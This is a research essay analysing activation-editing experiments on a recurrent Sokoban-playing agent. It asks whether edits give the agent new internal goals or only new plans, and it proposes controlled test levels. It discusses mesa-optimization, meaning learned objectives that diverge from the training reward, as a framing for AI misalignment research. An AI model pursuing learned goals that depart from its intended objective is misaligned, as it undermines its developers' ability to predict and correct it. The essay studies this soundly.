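The rise from 49.3% to 82.5% cannot show that deadlocks caused the failures, because three attempts will usually do better than one anyway. If each box edit worked independently with a probability of 49.3%, at least one of three would work 87% of the time. The same calculation for agent directions gives 20%, almost exactly the reported figure. Testing the deadlock explanation would require comparing the failure rates for directions that cause a deadlock and directions that don't.

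If the deadlock pattern is real, it could mean that the terminal objective survives the edit and the network rejects moves that would make the level unsolvable. It could also come from a local habit of avoiding certain pushes near walls. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network may instead have malfunctioned because the edit contradicted the old plan. They edited only the square where the box, target or agent currently stood, so the activations at other squares still described that plan.

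A proposed test of that explanation is to write a complete, consistent path into the wall and remove every trace of the old plan from the board. If the agent still did not make the push, contradictory activations would no longer be a good explanation.

The detour study by Bush and colleagues is limited because it counts only solved levels. The single-move study has the opposite limitation, because its score ignores whether the agent solves the level. An edit that permanently sends a box to an unrewarded square therefore scores the same as one that causes a harmless detour, as long as the agent's next move is the intended one.

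### Higher scores near the output

The edits to path channels are also meant to change single moves. In 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues took 10,000 moves from Boxoban levels and counted an edit as successful if it made the agent take any alternative action they targeted.

| Channels edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Agent movement | 53.2% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1% |
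| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Next action, spread over the whole board | 99.7% |

The researchers attribute the low score for agent movement to not filtering out cases where the agent was pushing a box, since these channels affect the action only when it isn't. They also conclude that editing channels works better than editing through probes. The difference is large for agent movement, at 53.2% against 20.7%, but for box movement the scores are 86.3% and 82.5%, with overlapping margins of error. The earlier study's box-movement figure comes from hard levels, while the later study mostly used medium ones.

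Edits to the channels that feed the action head directly have the highest success rate. These channels encode only the next move and hold no information about where any box should end up. A researcher who ignored the network's output and chose the move by hand would succeed every time, but nobody would say that the agent's goal had changed. An edit's success rate depends heavily on how close the edit is to the output, so it doesn't measure how much the agent's goals have changed.

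The score can also miss a real change. In the two-box level described at the beginning, the direct solution starts with two steps left, one step up and three pushes to the right. A shortest solution that swaps the boxes' targets can start with the same six moves, because the agent can then walk round and push the upper box down to the lower target. An agent that had come to prefer the swapped assignment might look unchanged for six moves, so testing for such a preference requires following whole episodes.

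An edit can change whether the agent solves a level without changing its goal. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's action head with a small probe that works at any board size, then edited the network's weights to help it on boards much larger than those it was trained on. On a 40×40 board, the unedited network's path activity faded after 10 to 15 squares, so the segments from the box and the target never met. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let the activity travel further. The network then solved a zigzag level at sizes up to 25×25, whereas before the edit it had failed above 15×15.

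With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40×40 board got stuck in a loop and activity elsewhere became chaotic. The shift from failure to success and then to chaos requires a change only in how well the agent can build a plan, not in its goal.

### The 13-square path

One published edit made the network choose a longer route without marking the shorter one as unused. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box can reach its target by a 13-square path on the left or a 7-square path on the right. The network normally chooses the shorter path because that path's two halves meet sooner.

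To remove this head start, the researchers wrote both paths into the hidden state before the first move, each missing its last two squares. The network extended both paths to the target. The longer path arrived with stronger activity and suppressed the shorter one. The researchers attributed the stronger activity to the kernels that extend paths in a straight line.

In a second run, three squares were missing on the left and two on the right. This time the shorter path won, although only one square of the starting plan had changed and the path lengths were still 13 and 7. The path with less left to complete won, and activation strength decided the case where both had the same amount left.

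By the training reward, the longer path was a poor choice. Suppose this is the last box and count only the pushes. The 7-square path then earns 11 − 0.7 = 10.3 points and the 13-square path 9.7. With the training discount, the values are about 8.5 and 6.5, a larger gap. (The real costs also depend on turns, because the agent needs at least two extra moves to get round a box and push it in a new direction.)

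So this edited network gives up reward where the unedited one would not, which meets half of the criterion for a new end. It doesn't meet the other half, because there is no evidence that the network will bring about a particular outcome by whatever route is open. "Use the left path" is a route, and the network dropped it when one square was missing. Both paths also take the same box to the same target.

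A narrower weakness is that the case covers only one level and one network, and the competition between directions is not perfectly symmetrical. In another level with two equally good paths, a slightly stronger connection in the box-down channel broke the tie. Another proposed control, repeating the experiment with the board mirrored and rotated as Bush and colleagues did with their detours, would show whether the left path won because of its shape or its direction.

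### A learned value or a way of searching

Taufeeque and colleagues go much further and interpret the path activity as a learned value function, a score for how good each plan is. Positive and negative signals spread along a path, and the network chooses the path with more activity. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for each step, but in their view the levels of path activity "do not capture plan length at all". If so, the network chooses plans by a value that differs from its training reward, though they call the difference benign.

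On this basis they say that the network is a mesa-optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the term for a trained system that itself searches for options that score well on an internal objective. This objective may differ from the one used in training. If the claim is right, a small Sokoban network is an example of a system whose learned goal researchers can find and compare with its reward.

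The path activity only partly resembles a value function. An ordinary action-value function estimates the total reward that will follow a move from the current state of the whole board. It can rank any two moves, and it would rate the 7-square path higher by the amounts worked out above. The path activity is spread over squares, and the network handles each box separately, with a plan and a set of values in every layer. This activity settles through repeated exchange between neighbouring squares. Directions compete at the same square, so nothing in this mechanism compares two complete plans that share no squares.

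Taufeeque and colleagues think the network's value head probably works by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the network does estimate how much a long plan reduces the reward, but it doesn't use that estimate to choose the path. The activity in the path channels also depends partly on path length, since it fades on very large boards.

A simpler reading is that the 13-square case shows how the search runs. Breadth-first search, a standard way of finding a route on a grid, explores all squares one step away, then all squares two steps away, and so on. It can stop at the first route it finds without comparing lengths, because that route is always the shortest. If it starts with a long route already nearly complete, it may return that one instead. This wouldn't show that breadth-first search values long routes or that its goal leaves out length. The search relies on no route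 having a head start, and the intervention removed that condition.

This reading predicts both results of the experiment, including the change when one more square was missing, and explains why the unedited agent usually takes short paths. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer a learned value that omits length over a search that finds short routes because of the order in which it explores. The search explanation seems better because it requires fewer assumptions.

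The network could still have an internal goal. Breadth-first search needs a test for when to stop, and here that test could be whether a path connects a box to a target. Bush and colleagues suggest something similar. They think the agent judges possible plans by whether they give a feasible route from a box to a target, and they saw such plans form in levels with five or six boxes, although training levels have only four. Such a network might still count as a mesa-optimizer under a loose definition. Its internal goal would then be close to the terminal objective, and we could learn nothing about that goal from the missing path length.

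However, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network does not search. Researchers later found competing paths in the same trained network, which removed one reason for that conclusion, but there were two others. First, a probe had failed to find a value for each plan. Second, the network did not need more thinking steps on levels where A*, a classical algorithm that explores the most promising positions first, had to examine more positions.

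Neither reason is strong. A probe for a plan's total value could easily miss scores spread over many squares, and a network can search without resembling A*. But nobody has yet shown that path activity predicts the result of a plan, as the 2024 definition of search would require. The two papers are easier to reconcile if we say that the network explores alternatives and settles on one, but hasn't been shown to estimate how much reward each would bring.

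The dispute affects how we interpret edits. Strengthening "down" at a box's square changes the agent's plan. If that activity is also a value, the edit makes the agent value "down" more highly too. Every successful edit to a box's path would then change a value by definition, even if the change lasts for one push and the box still ends up on the same target. We therefore can't tell from an edit's location in the network whether the agent has a new goal.

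## Testing whether a box-to-target assignment has become an end

The arrows that a probe reads from the network usually lead from a particular box to a particular target. If an edit redirects them and the box ends up on a different target, that alone does not show that the agent's goal is now to have that box there. A program can have a definite pairing of boxes and targets at every moment without any of those pairs being its goal, as ordinary Sokoban solvers do.

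### Assignments in Sokoban solvers

People wrote programs to solve Sokoban by search long before the DRC. The University of Alberta's *Sokoban Publications* lists papers on the subject by Andreas Junghanns and Jonathan Schaeffer from 1997 onwards. A solver of this kind explores many positions and needs a quick estimate of how much work remains in each. Pereira, Holte and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Heuristic and Tie-Breaking for Optimally Solving Sokoban*, a paper that Schaeffer co-wrote, describe the standard estimate. For each box *b* and target *g*, the solver finds δ(*b*, *g*), the fewest pushes that would take *b* to *g* if there were no other boxes. It then finds the assignment *M*\* with the lowest total and computes

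estimate = Σ δ(*b*, *g*) over the pairs in *M*\* + 2*L*,

where *L* counts pairs of adjacent boxes that stand in each other's way. In the two-box level drawn at the beginning, the direct assignment needs 3 + 3 pushes and the swapped one 5 + 5, so the estimate is 6.

The estimate never exceeds the true number of pushes, but it can be far too low. For the first of 90 standard puzzles, a refined version used by Pereira and colleagues gives 97 pushes, the same number as the best known solution. For the fiftieth, it gives 100, but the best known solution takes 370.

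The solver recomputes the matching at each new position and changes the pairs whenever another assignment has a shorter total distance, so its finished solution may use an assignment quite unlike the first one. If a programmer corrupts the table of distances so that the swapped assignment looks shorter, the solver may return a longer solution with the boxes on each other's targets, but it still stops only when every box is on a target. An edit to the DRC might likewise change its assignment without changing its goal.

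### What the unedited agent does with its assignments

The DRC also revises its assignments as it plans. Bush and colleagues show five examples. In one, the upper-left box can reach only the leftmost target. For three ticks, the decoded plan sends both this box and the lower-left box there. By the fifth tick, the lower-left box has a path to one of the upper targets instead. In another, two boxes have paths to the lower-right target, and again the box that can't reach any other target keeps its path.

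This is what we would expect if assignments serve the terminal objective. Bush and colleagues take it as a sign that the agent has learned that a box on a target keeps other boxes off that target. But we can't tell from five chosen examples how regularly this happens, and one path might simply have been stronger than the other.

Sometimes the agent fails to resolve the conflict. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) describe a medium training level in which their unedited agent puts a box on a target, takes it off to make room for a second box, then swaps them again, and keeps doing this indefinitely. They say such cases are rare and compare them to Sussman's anomaly, a known weakness of planners that deal with one subgoal at a time. Someone who saw an edited agent do this could easily conclude that the edit had made it pursue that target no matter what.

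An unedited agent can also keep an assignment when its route is blocked. In five more levels, Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route after the first step. The agent found a new route each time, and in at least four of the levels it still pushed the same box to the same target. The unedited agent therefore met half of the criterion for a new end, which is reaching the same outcome by another route. It may have kept the assignment because the other boxes needed the other targets, so a test of an edited assignment needs levels in which the unedited agent would choose a different assignment.

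### What the next-target probe can show

If the network had a single representation of where the next box should go, a researcher could edit that instead of a whole path. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for one with a next-target probe, which learned to output 1 on the target square that would receive the next box and 0 everywhere else. As mentioned earlier, the probe scored low, with an F1 of 54.3 and an average success rate of 4.6% for edits.

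The best-case score, which allows three attempts, was 13.2%. Three independent attempts with a 4.6% chance each would succeed at least once in 13.2% of cases, so the higher score is no evidence that the edit works better when the alternative is sensible.

The low figures are good evidence that this probe is a poor tool for changing the agent's behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the network doesn't represent its next target. A probe learns whatever predicts its label, and Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2025 that their earlier probes had put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The edit changed only the target's own square, so the arrows on the rest of the board still led to the old target. The score also depends on the agent's next action, but plans for different targets can begin with the same moves, as they do for the first six moves in the two-box level.

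A next-target probe identifies the target of the next placement but not the box that will go there, so even a perfect one would not decode an assignment. None of the probes in the 2024 paper decodes the pairing directly. For now, a researcher has to find the assignment by following the arrows from each box and change it by rewriting those arrows.

### Raising the cost of the assignment

A researcher can test whether an edited assignment is a new goal or only a new plan by making it progressively harder to carry out and seeing when the agent gives it up. This is a proposed test that neither group has run.

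An example level has four boxes, A to D. Boxes C and D start beside their targets. Boxes A and B can each reach either of the other two targets, 1 and 2. The unedited agent puts A on 1 and B on 2, and the edit is meant to swap these assignments. In the main version, the shortest solution with the default assignment takes 30 moves and returns 11.0, while the shortest with the swap takes 36 and returns 10.4. The researcher then moves some walls so that the swap takes 60 moves and returns 8.0, and finally changes the level so that putting A on 2 makes it unsolvable. The default solution takes 30 moves in all three versions.

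The three grades of change described earlier predict different results. The table also includes a version in which the assignments tie, to check that the edit has any effect.

| Shortest solution with the swap | Return given up | Tie-breaker | Paid preference | Overriding end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 moves | 0 | swap | swap | swap |
| 36 moves | 0.6 | default | swap, if it is worth 0.6 | swap |
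| 60 moves | 3.0 | default | swap, if it is worth 3.0 | swap |
| none | 20.0 | default | default | A on target 2, level unsolved |

The last loss assumes that the agent places three boxes and then runs out of time at 120 steps, for a return of −9. With the smaller step penalty used by Bush and colleagues, the two detours reduce the return by only 0.06 and 0.3. If the first three boxes arrive at the same times in every version, the discounted losses under the training reward of Taufeeque and colleagues are about 1.0, 3.5 and 5.8. The 60-move detour then loses more than half as much as failing the level.

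A small change is enough to make an assignment block the solution. Here is the two-box level again, without its bottom row of floor:

```
########
#      #
# $  . #
#  @   #
# $  . #
########
```

The lower box now stands against the bottom wall, so the agent can't get below it to push it up, and the box can reach only the lower target. The direct solution still takes 14 moves. But if the agent pushes the upper box down to the lower target, the lower box can't reach a free target.

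No agent can complete the swap in this version, so "swap the boxes" is a poor description of the candidate end. The researcher should name a single box-target pair from the start, such as "the upper box on the lower target". The description also has to identify boxes by position or some other visible feature, because the network's input doesn't label individual boxes and a name like "box A" wouldn't refer to anything in a new level.

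The procedure would be as follows.

1. Find the shortest solution for each assignment. An ordinary solver treats the boxes as interchangeable and returns whichever assignment is cheapest, so it needs a version with labelled boxes. It must also count every move. Pereira and colleagues count only pushes, but the agent pays for walking too.
2. Run the unedited agent on every version, with a few thinking steps at the start. Keep only the sets of levels in which it reliably solves every version with the default assignment, apart from the tied one.
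3. Make the same edit, at the same strength, in every version before the agent's first move. The edit should touch only squares whose surroundings stay the same, so that the researcher doesn't have to adapt it to each new set of walls.
4. Follow each box push by push, and record the assignment, the number of moves and whether the agent solves the level.
5. Repeat all of this in mirrored and rotated copies, in case the edit has only made the agent favour a direction.

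The edit should end before the boxes have moved far, because progress towards an assignment reduces the number of moves needed to finish it. In the original two-box level, the agent can push the upper box to the lower target in ten moves. From there, completing the swap takes 12 more moves and going back to the direct assignment takes 14, so an agent with no preference between the assignments should complete the swap. If an edit has to last for all ten moves, the researcher must recalculate the move counts from the position where the edit ends.

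Most current edits would probably fail early in this test. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported that once they stopped enforcing a worse plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. If the agent treated an edited assignment the same way, it would return to the default in the 36-move version.

### Why a long detour proves little

If the agent accepted the 60-move swap, the table would suggest a strong preference or an overriding end. That reading assumes the agent weighs extra moves against outcomes, but the 13-square case described earlier suggests this network may not do so when it chooses a path. An edited agent might take 60 moves simply because the paths for the swap connected before the default ones could form.

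Even an unedited agent can keep a plan that has become longer than necessary. Bush and colleagues removed a wall during the first few steps of five levels, which opened a shorter route for one of the boxes. The agent switched to the shorter route in three levels and kept its longer plan in the other two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. Two examples are not much evidence, but they show how an agent can take extra moves without any preference for what those moves bring.

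The most useful control would be a detour of the same length. Using the same method, the researcher writes a 60-move plan that takes every box to its *default* target by a long route. If the agent follows this plan as readily as the 60-move swap, the assignment doesn't explain why it accepts the long route. If it abandons the long default plan but keeps the swap, the assignment is a better explanation.

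The researcher also needs to test whether the unedited agent responds to the number of moves an assignment takes. The researcher can lengthen the default assignment to 36 and then 60 moves while another assignment stays at 30. An agent that responds to the number of moves should switch to the shorter assignment at some point. If the unedited agent never switches, the number of extra moves an edited agent accepts can't be used to measure how strongly it prefers an assignment.

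The source of the extra moves also matters. Bush and colleagues think the agent mainly plans routes for boxes and then adds its own walking where needed. A swap could therefore have short box paths but require a long walk between them, and the extra walking might hardly affect the competition between paths. Levels where the swap lengthens the box paths should be kept separate from levels where it lengthens the walk. Otherwise an agent might seem to have a strong preference in half the levels and none in the rest.

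Giving the default and swapped paths an equal start would not be enough, because the longer path won from an equal start in the 13-square case.

The version in which the swap blocks the solution largely avoids this problem, because the agent loses the whole level instead of a few moves. The reassignments Bush and colleagues observed also suggest that an unedited agent tends to drop an assignment that leaves a box without a target. If an edited agent put the upper box on the lower target and left it there in many levels that the unedited agent solves, that would be new behavior. The edit could still have fixed a path so firmly that the agent followed it into a deadlock. To rule that out, the researcher has to block the path and see whether the agent brings the same box to the same target by another route.

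### Five targets for four boxes

With a fifth target added, the agent can solve the level by filling any four. The final board shows which target it left empty, so the researcher can see one kind of preference without tracing every push.

There are now 120 possible assignments, 24 for each choice of empty target. All of them return 14 − 0.1*n* if the level ends when every box is on a target. The final board therefore shows a preference among targets, but not which box went where. The surplus-target test is well suited to the claim that the edit made the agent bring *some* box to the upper-right target. Testing a claim about the upper box in particular still requires tracing the pushes.

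Successive versions of this level can also make it harder to solve using the fifth target. Suppose the agent can fill the four nearest targets in 30 moves, while any solution using the fifth takes at least 36 moves in the first version and 60 in the second. In the last version, the fifth target lies in a doorway, and a box standing there cuts the agent off from a box it has yet to move. If that box has to pass through the same doorway, the agent can't solve the level using the fifth target. The table's predictions still apply, with "uses the fifth target" replacing the swap, as do the controls for long detours.

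This test is also a proposal, and nobody has shown that the agent can handle a surplus target. In the nearest evidence, Bush and colleagues' agent still formed plans in levels with five or six boxes, but those levels had equal numbers of boxes and targets. With a target left over, the network may extend a path backwards from it that reaches no free box. The path might fade, or it might divert a box that already has a target and start the kind of endless swapping described above. The unedited agent therefore has to play the surplus-target levels first, and the researcher should discard any layout it can't solve consistently.

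The researcher should also check how the game software detects that a level is solved. Some programs might test whether any target is empty, which in ordinary levels is equivalent to testing whether any box is off target. With five targets and four boxes, such a program would never register the level as solved or give the finishing bonus, and the agent would keep moving boxes until time ran out.

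An edit might also make the agent avoid a target by hiding it. If the edit weakens the target channels at one square, the network may plan as though no target were there. In a surplus-target level, the agent would then solve the level with the other four targets, just as it would if it preferred them. Making the same edit in a level with only four targets helps to separate these cases. An agent with a mild preference against the target should still use it, because the level can't be solved otherwise, while an agent that no longer detects the target should leave it empty and fail. But an agent with an overriding aversion to the target would also fail, so we can't tell from a failure whether the edit changed the agent's goal or its information about the board.

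## Testing whether an order of placing boxes has become an end

An agent has to place the boxes in some order, and the walls or its starting position may be enough to explain which one it uses. Always placing the upper box first therefore doesn't show by itself that the agent prefers that order.

People use the word "subgoal" for three things in Sokoban. The first is placing a box, which means getting it onto a target. The second is following an order, such as placing the upper box before the lower one even when the agent could place the lower one at once. The third is clearing a passage, which means pushing a box aside so that the agent or another box can get through. An agent may do any of these regularly just because it helps solve levels.

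### Orders that a level requires

A toy-block puzzle that Gerald Sussman described in 1973 shows why order and clearing are easy to confuse. Block C stands on block A, and block B stands beside them. The goals are to have A on B and B on C. A planner that starts with "A on B" moves C off A and puts A on B, but then has to remove A to put B on C. A planner that starts with "B on C" achieves that goal in one move, but leaves A at the bottom of the pile. The short solution is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. It requires both the right order of goals and a clearing move that achieves neither goal.

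*On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings* (Koehler and Hoffmann, 2011) defines two ways a goal B can come before a goal A. Both definitions concern every reachable state *s* in which the planner has just achieved A while B is still false.

- The order is *forced* if no plan from any such *s* achieves B.
- The order is *reasonable* if no plan from any such *s* achieves B without undoing A, at least for a time.

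Every forced order is therefore also reasonable. In the block puzzle, putting B on C before putting A on B is reasonable but not forced, because the planner can always lift a block again. Koehler and Hoffmann say that most planning benchmarks of their time contained no forced orders. Sokoban levels can easily contain them, because the agent can't pull a box back.

The made-up level on the left below has a forced order. The level on the right is the same except for one missing wall square, which opens a second passage between the rooms.

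```
One passage     Two passages

#######         #######
#   ###         #   ###
#@$  .#         #@$  .#
#   # #         #   # #
##### #         ## ## #
#  .$ #         #  .$ #
#     #         #     #
#######         #######
```

When only one passage leads to the lower room, the agent has to walk round the upper box, go down and place the lower box first. It then comes back and pushes the upper box onto the upper target, finishing in 23 moves. If it starts by pushing the upper box to the right, it earns a point after three moves, but the box then blocks the passage and the agent can't move it out of the corner. The first of these pushes already makes the level unsolvable, because it puts the box in the agent's path, and the agent can push it aside only into a corner without a target.

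With two passages, the agent should place the upper box first. It can do that in three moves, walk down through the new opening and finish in 14 moves. Placing the lower box first takes 19, even if the agent gives the upper box its first push on the way down.

Koehler and Hoffmann prove that checking for either kind of order is PSPACE-hard, so in general it is at least as hard as solving a planning problem. Test levels, however, are small enough to check. The one-passage level has 23 free squares, so there are at most 5,313 ways to arrange two boxes and an agent. Four boxes and an agent on 40 free squares give about 3.3 million, which a program can still search. The program should look for a complete solution with each order, because the definition of a forced order depends only on whether B remains reachable, and a Sokoban agent may be able to fill one target only by giving up another for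 good.

### The reward slightly favours early placement

As mentioned earlier, the training discount breaks the tie between solutions of equal length when they place boxes at different times. A first box placed at step 10 adds 0.97¹⁰ = 0.737 to the discounted return, while one placed at step 20 adds 0.544. (The earlier figure of 0.20 for this difference leaves the first step undiscounted.)

The differences add up over several boxes. Suppose one order places the four boxes at steps 10, 15, 20 and 30, and another places them at steps 20, 24, 27 and 30. The first three placements are worth 1.91 in the early order and 1.46 in the late one, a difference of 0.45. Under the training reward of Taufeeque and colleagues, adding two moves at the end of the early solution loses about 0.34, so the early order would still be worth more. Adding three moves loses about 0.50, which would make it worth less.

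An unedited agent may therefore regularly prefer to place nearby boxes first, even when this takes an extra move or two, without having any end beyond its training reward. The order is free only if the placement times match, as in the two-box level drawn at the beginning.

### What the network holds about order

The box directions don't show which box goes first, so in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a next-box probe, which works like the next-target probe but marks the box the agent will move next. Its F1 score was 74.2, compared with 54.3 for the next-target probe. Some of its correct predictions may be easy, because while the agent is pushing a box along a corridor, the next box to move is nearly always that same box. A more informative test would score the probe only when the agent has finished with one box and is about to choose another.

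Edits made using the next-box probe changed the agent's action as intended in 5.5% of cases on average. As with the next-target probe, the best-case score (15.1%) was no better than three independent attempts at that average rate would achieve by chance (15.6%).

Even a perfect next-box probe would give only part of an order. Koehler and Hoffmann distinguish the order in which a planner works on its goals from the order in which the finished plan achieves them, and the probe is closer to measuring the first. If the agent pushes the upper box halfway, places the lower one and then returns, the upper box moves first but reaches a target second. A claim that an edit changed the order of placement must therefore be based on when boxes reach targets.

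The long-term path channels also store part of the order, because they hold the later of two planned pushes that use the same square. Suppose one box will go right from a square and another will later go down from it. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2025 that activity in the short-term channel for "right" lowers the gate *j* of the short-term channel for "down", which keeps the later push out of that channel. Once the agent has pushed the first box, the new image of the board cancels the activity for "right". The gate then opens and the push down enters the short-term channel.

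A researcher could try to reverse the order by swapping the two entries, so that "down" becomes the short-term push and "right" the long-term one. Even if this proposed edit worked, as far as we know it would change the agent's plan rather than its goal. The network would use up the stored order as the agent made the pushes, and nothing in the mechanism would carry the order over to a level where the paths don't cross.

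Most choices between boxes don't involve a shared square. Since Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the network switches between boxes, a researcher doesn't know what to edit to change the order in general. The researcher might be able to delay the lower box by suppressing its path channels until the upper box is on a target, but would then be imposing the order at every step and would learn little about the agent's ends.

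### Placing any box now

The reward of +1 per box could have taught the agent a rival end, which is to place whichever box it can place soonest. As explained earlier, the matching −1 prevents these points from changing which policy is best, but training may not produce the best policy. In levels where any order works, an agent with this habit still solves the level, so training on those levels would have done little to remove it.

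Some of the unedited agent's failures look like this habit. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) looked at levels that the agent solves only with six thinking steps, and found that without those steps it pushes the first box onto a target about four steps too early. In one example, the agent without thinking steps first moves box C one square to the right, then blocks box B's way while trying to place box A. With thinking steps, it places A first and leaves room for the other two.

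Thinking steps give the network more time to plan without changing its weights or the board. If the agent stops placing boxes early when it has more time, an unfinished plan explains the early placement better than a separate goal does. An agent whose goal was to place any box as soon as possible should still do so after thinking, and might even find a quicker way.

This evidence covers only levels that the agent fails without extra thinking steps and solves with them. On medium levels, six thinking steps turned 6.9% of levels from failures into successes and 2.2% from successes into failures. Another 16.5% stayed unsolved, and the average of four steps doesn't cover those. Selecting levels where the hurried run failed also makes hurry look more typical than it is. Extra time doesn't always improve the order, either. In another example, the agent that had time to think started with box B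 and had to backtrack for A, C and D, which took longer than its usual solution. So the agent's order can change for better or worse without any edit.

The agent's behaviour in a level it has already locked could provide further evidence. Taufeeque and colleagues mention in passing that their agent goes round in cycles in locked levels until time runs out, but they do not report how often. If the agent does this while it could still place another box, the behaviour counts against "place any box now". It would also depart from the training reward, because every step is penalised anyway and another placement would add a point. If the agent cycles only after placing every box it can, its behaviour fits the reward and "place any box now" equally well. Recording which boxes are still placeable when the cycling begins would distinguish the two cases.

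The endless swapping of two boxes on one target, described earlier, is also ambiguous. It could equally come from a rule to fill any empty target immediately or from a planner that deals with one box at a time, as in Sussman's puzzle.

The one-passage level separates the goal of placing any box as soon as possible from the goal of solving the level, because the quickest placement makes the level unsolvable. An agent with the first goal should push right three times. An agent whose terminal objective is to solve the level should walk past the upper box and come back for it later. With the training discount factor of 0.97 per step, the solution has a discounted return of about 4.6, while placing the upper box and then running out of time has a return of about −2.2. The discount factor would have to fall to about 0.865 before the quick placement became the better choice.

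Failing this level would not by itself show the rival end, since the agent fails some levels anyway. The result needs to be compared with the two-passage level, where the same three pushes begin the best solution. An agent that places the upper box first when there are two passages and last when there is one is adapting its order to the terminal objective. If it places the upper box first in both, over many rotated and mirrored copies and after several thinking steps, "place any box now" becomes a serious explanation. Nobody has reported this comparison, and it should start with the unedited agent, since training alone could have produced the habit.

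### Levels for testing an edited order

A researcher can use the same levels to test an edit meant to change the order. Suppose one edit makes the agent place the upper box first and another makes it place the lower box first. The next-box edits are too weak for this, so the test still needs a better edit. Adding the original two-box level gives six combinations of edit and level.

| Level | Upper box first | Lower box first |
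|---|---|---|
| Original two-box level, order free | 14 moves | 14 moves |
| Two passages | 14 moves, the best order | 19 moves |
| One passage, order forced | Level becomes unsolvable | 23 moves, the only possible order |

The original level shows only whether the edits work, because both orders earn the full reward there. If an edit has only created a tie-breaker, the agent should return to the best order in the other two levels.

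With two passages, an agent that still places the lower box first takes at least five extra moves. It loses 0.5 points of undiscounted reward but about 1.5 points after discounting, because the finishing bonus comes five moves later and the first placement seven moves later. The agent could be preferring this order enough to give up reward for it, provided it doesn't also take equally long detours that leave the order unchanged.

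When the level has only one passage, an agent that places the upper box first can no longer solve it. If the agent then runs out of time, it scores −11 points instead of 9.7. An edit could cause this failure by making "upper box first" an overriding end or by leaving the agent unable to plan the longer walk. The other edit, which favors placing the lower box first, helps distinguish these explanations because that order is the only way to solve the level. If that edit also causes failures here, it is probably damaging the agent's planning.

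The locked level is also a weak test of order because the lower box never reaches a target. We can't tell whether the agent was following the order "upper, then lower" or just placing the upper box as soon as possible. A better level would put the lower box directly on the agent's way to the upper one, where a single push in passing would place it without delaying the upper box. An agent that is only placing the upper box as soon as possible should make that push. An agent whose end is the order has to leave the lower box unplaced, walk round it and return later. An agent following "place any box now" would also make the push, so the same level helps to exclude that explanation. The order should also persist when a new wall forces the agent to use different pushes to reach the same boxes.

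An agent may also keep to an order that ruins the level because it has misread the board, as happens with agents built from language models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, paired a planner model, which writes a subgoal in words, with an actor model, which chooses the moves. They tested the pairing on Sokoban levels with one or two boxes and on MiniGrid, another grid game. When the subgoal was blocked, GPT-5.6-sol as the actor correctly returned control to the planner in only 0.4% of cases. When the researchers supplied relevant facts about the board and kept the subgoal the same, it did so in 94.5% of cases. With random statements in the same format, it did so in 0.1%.

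An observer who saw only the original runs could have concluded that the actor would pursue its subgoal no matter what. The facts also helped when the subgoal was feasible, raising the share of first moves that made progress from 32.2% to 80.9% for a smaller actor, Qwen3-VL-8B.

Li and colleagues did not edit any activations, and their actor receives its subgoal as text from another model. The DRC has no written instruction and no planner to return control to, so these percentages can't predict how an edited DRC would behave. They do show that when an agent persists with a blocked subgoal, researchers need to check what it has understood about the board. For the DRC, researchers could read the value head, which estimates the reward still to come. In the one-passage level, this estimate should fall below zero after the fatal push. If it stays high, the edited agent may not have detected that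 the level is lost. If it falls and the agent keeps choosing the same order in new copies of the level, misreading the board becomes a less likely explanation, though the edit could also have disturbed the value head.

Testing whether a push was meant to clear a passage needs a different comparison. Suppose that after an edit the agent first pushes a certain box aside onto a square with no target. The researcher can widen the passage so that the box no longer blocks it, and leave everything else unchanged. If the push was only a means of getting through, the agent should now leave the box alone or take it straight to a target. If it still pushes the box to the same square, clearing the passage can't explain the move, and getting the box onto that square may be an end.

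## Testing whether an unrewarded square has become an end

An unrewarded square is the clearest candidate for a new end. If an edited agent leaves a box for good on a square with no target, the loss is obvious because the agent hasn't solved the level and never earns the finishing bonus. A changed assignment or order can still be part of a perfect solution, so a researcher has to count moves to find out whether the agent gave anything up.

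### A parked box, a passing box and a visiting agent

The claim that the agent has a certain square as a goal could mean that the goal is to leave a box there, to push a box across it, or to step on it. Only leaving a box there conflicts with the terminal objective. One example of such a square is the empty one between the two targets in the two-box level drawn at the beginning, where the direct solution takes 14 moves.

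| What happens on the square | Result | Undiscounted return given up |
|---|---|---|
| The agent steps on it | Solved in 16 moves | 0.2 |
| The upper box passes over it | Solved in 20 moves | 0.6 |
| The upper box stays on it | Unsolved | 21.6, if the agent places the lower box and runs out of time |

The square just left of the upper target is on the upper box's direct path, so a box crossing it isn't evidence that the square has become an end. A researcher can make a visit require a longer detour by choosing a square further from the usual path. A parking test can't be adjusted this way, because the agent either solves the level or doesn't. An agent with a mild preference for having a box on the square would therefore look unchanged in a parking test.

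The unrewarded square should also be one the agent can get the box back from. If one careless push puts a box in a corner, the agent can't show that it would rather have finished. The square between the targets is a better choice. Suppose the agent pushes the upper box there and then places the lower box, taking 16 moves. It can still finish in 16 more, by pushing the upper box left, up and then right onto its target, for a return of 8.8. If it instead leaves the box there until step 120, its return is −11. One bad push can't explain why it passed up the solution for most of the remaining 104 steps. The unedited agent should be run from the same position to check that it can find the 16-move solution.

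Even without an edit, the agent leaves at least one box off target whenever it fails an ordinary level. The test is therefore whether boxes end up on the chosen square more often than on comparable squares. An edit that only disrupts the agent's planning should scatter the boxes.

### Pacing

The unedited agent sometimes walks in a circle over unrewarded squares without touching a box. Each step loses 0.1 points, so a six-step circle loses 0.6. Someone who saw this only after an edit might well conclude that the edit had made the agent want to visit those squares.

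In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues studied 13,702 of these cycles in medium levels. Most began within the first five steps of an episode. The researchers suspected that the agent cycled to gain time to plan, which would explain why six thinking steps remove about 75% of the early cycles. In another test, when the agent was about to begin a cycle of length *N*, they made it take *N* thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps, about as long as a typical solution.

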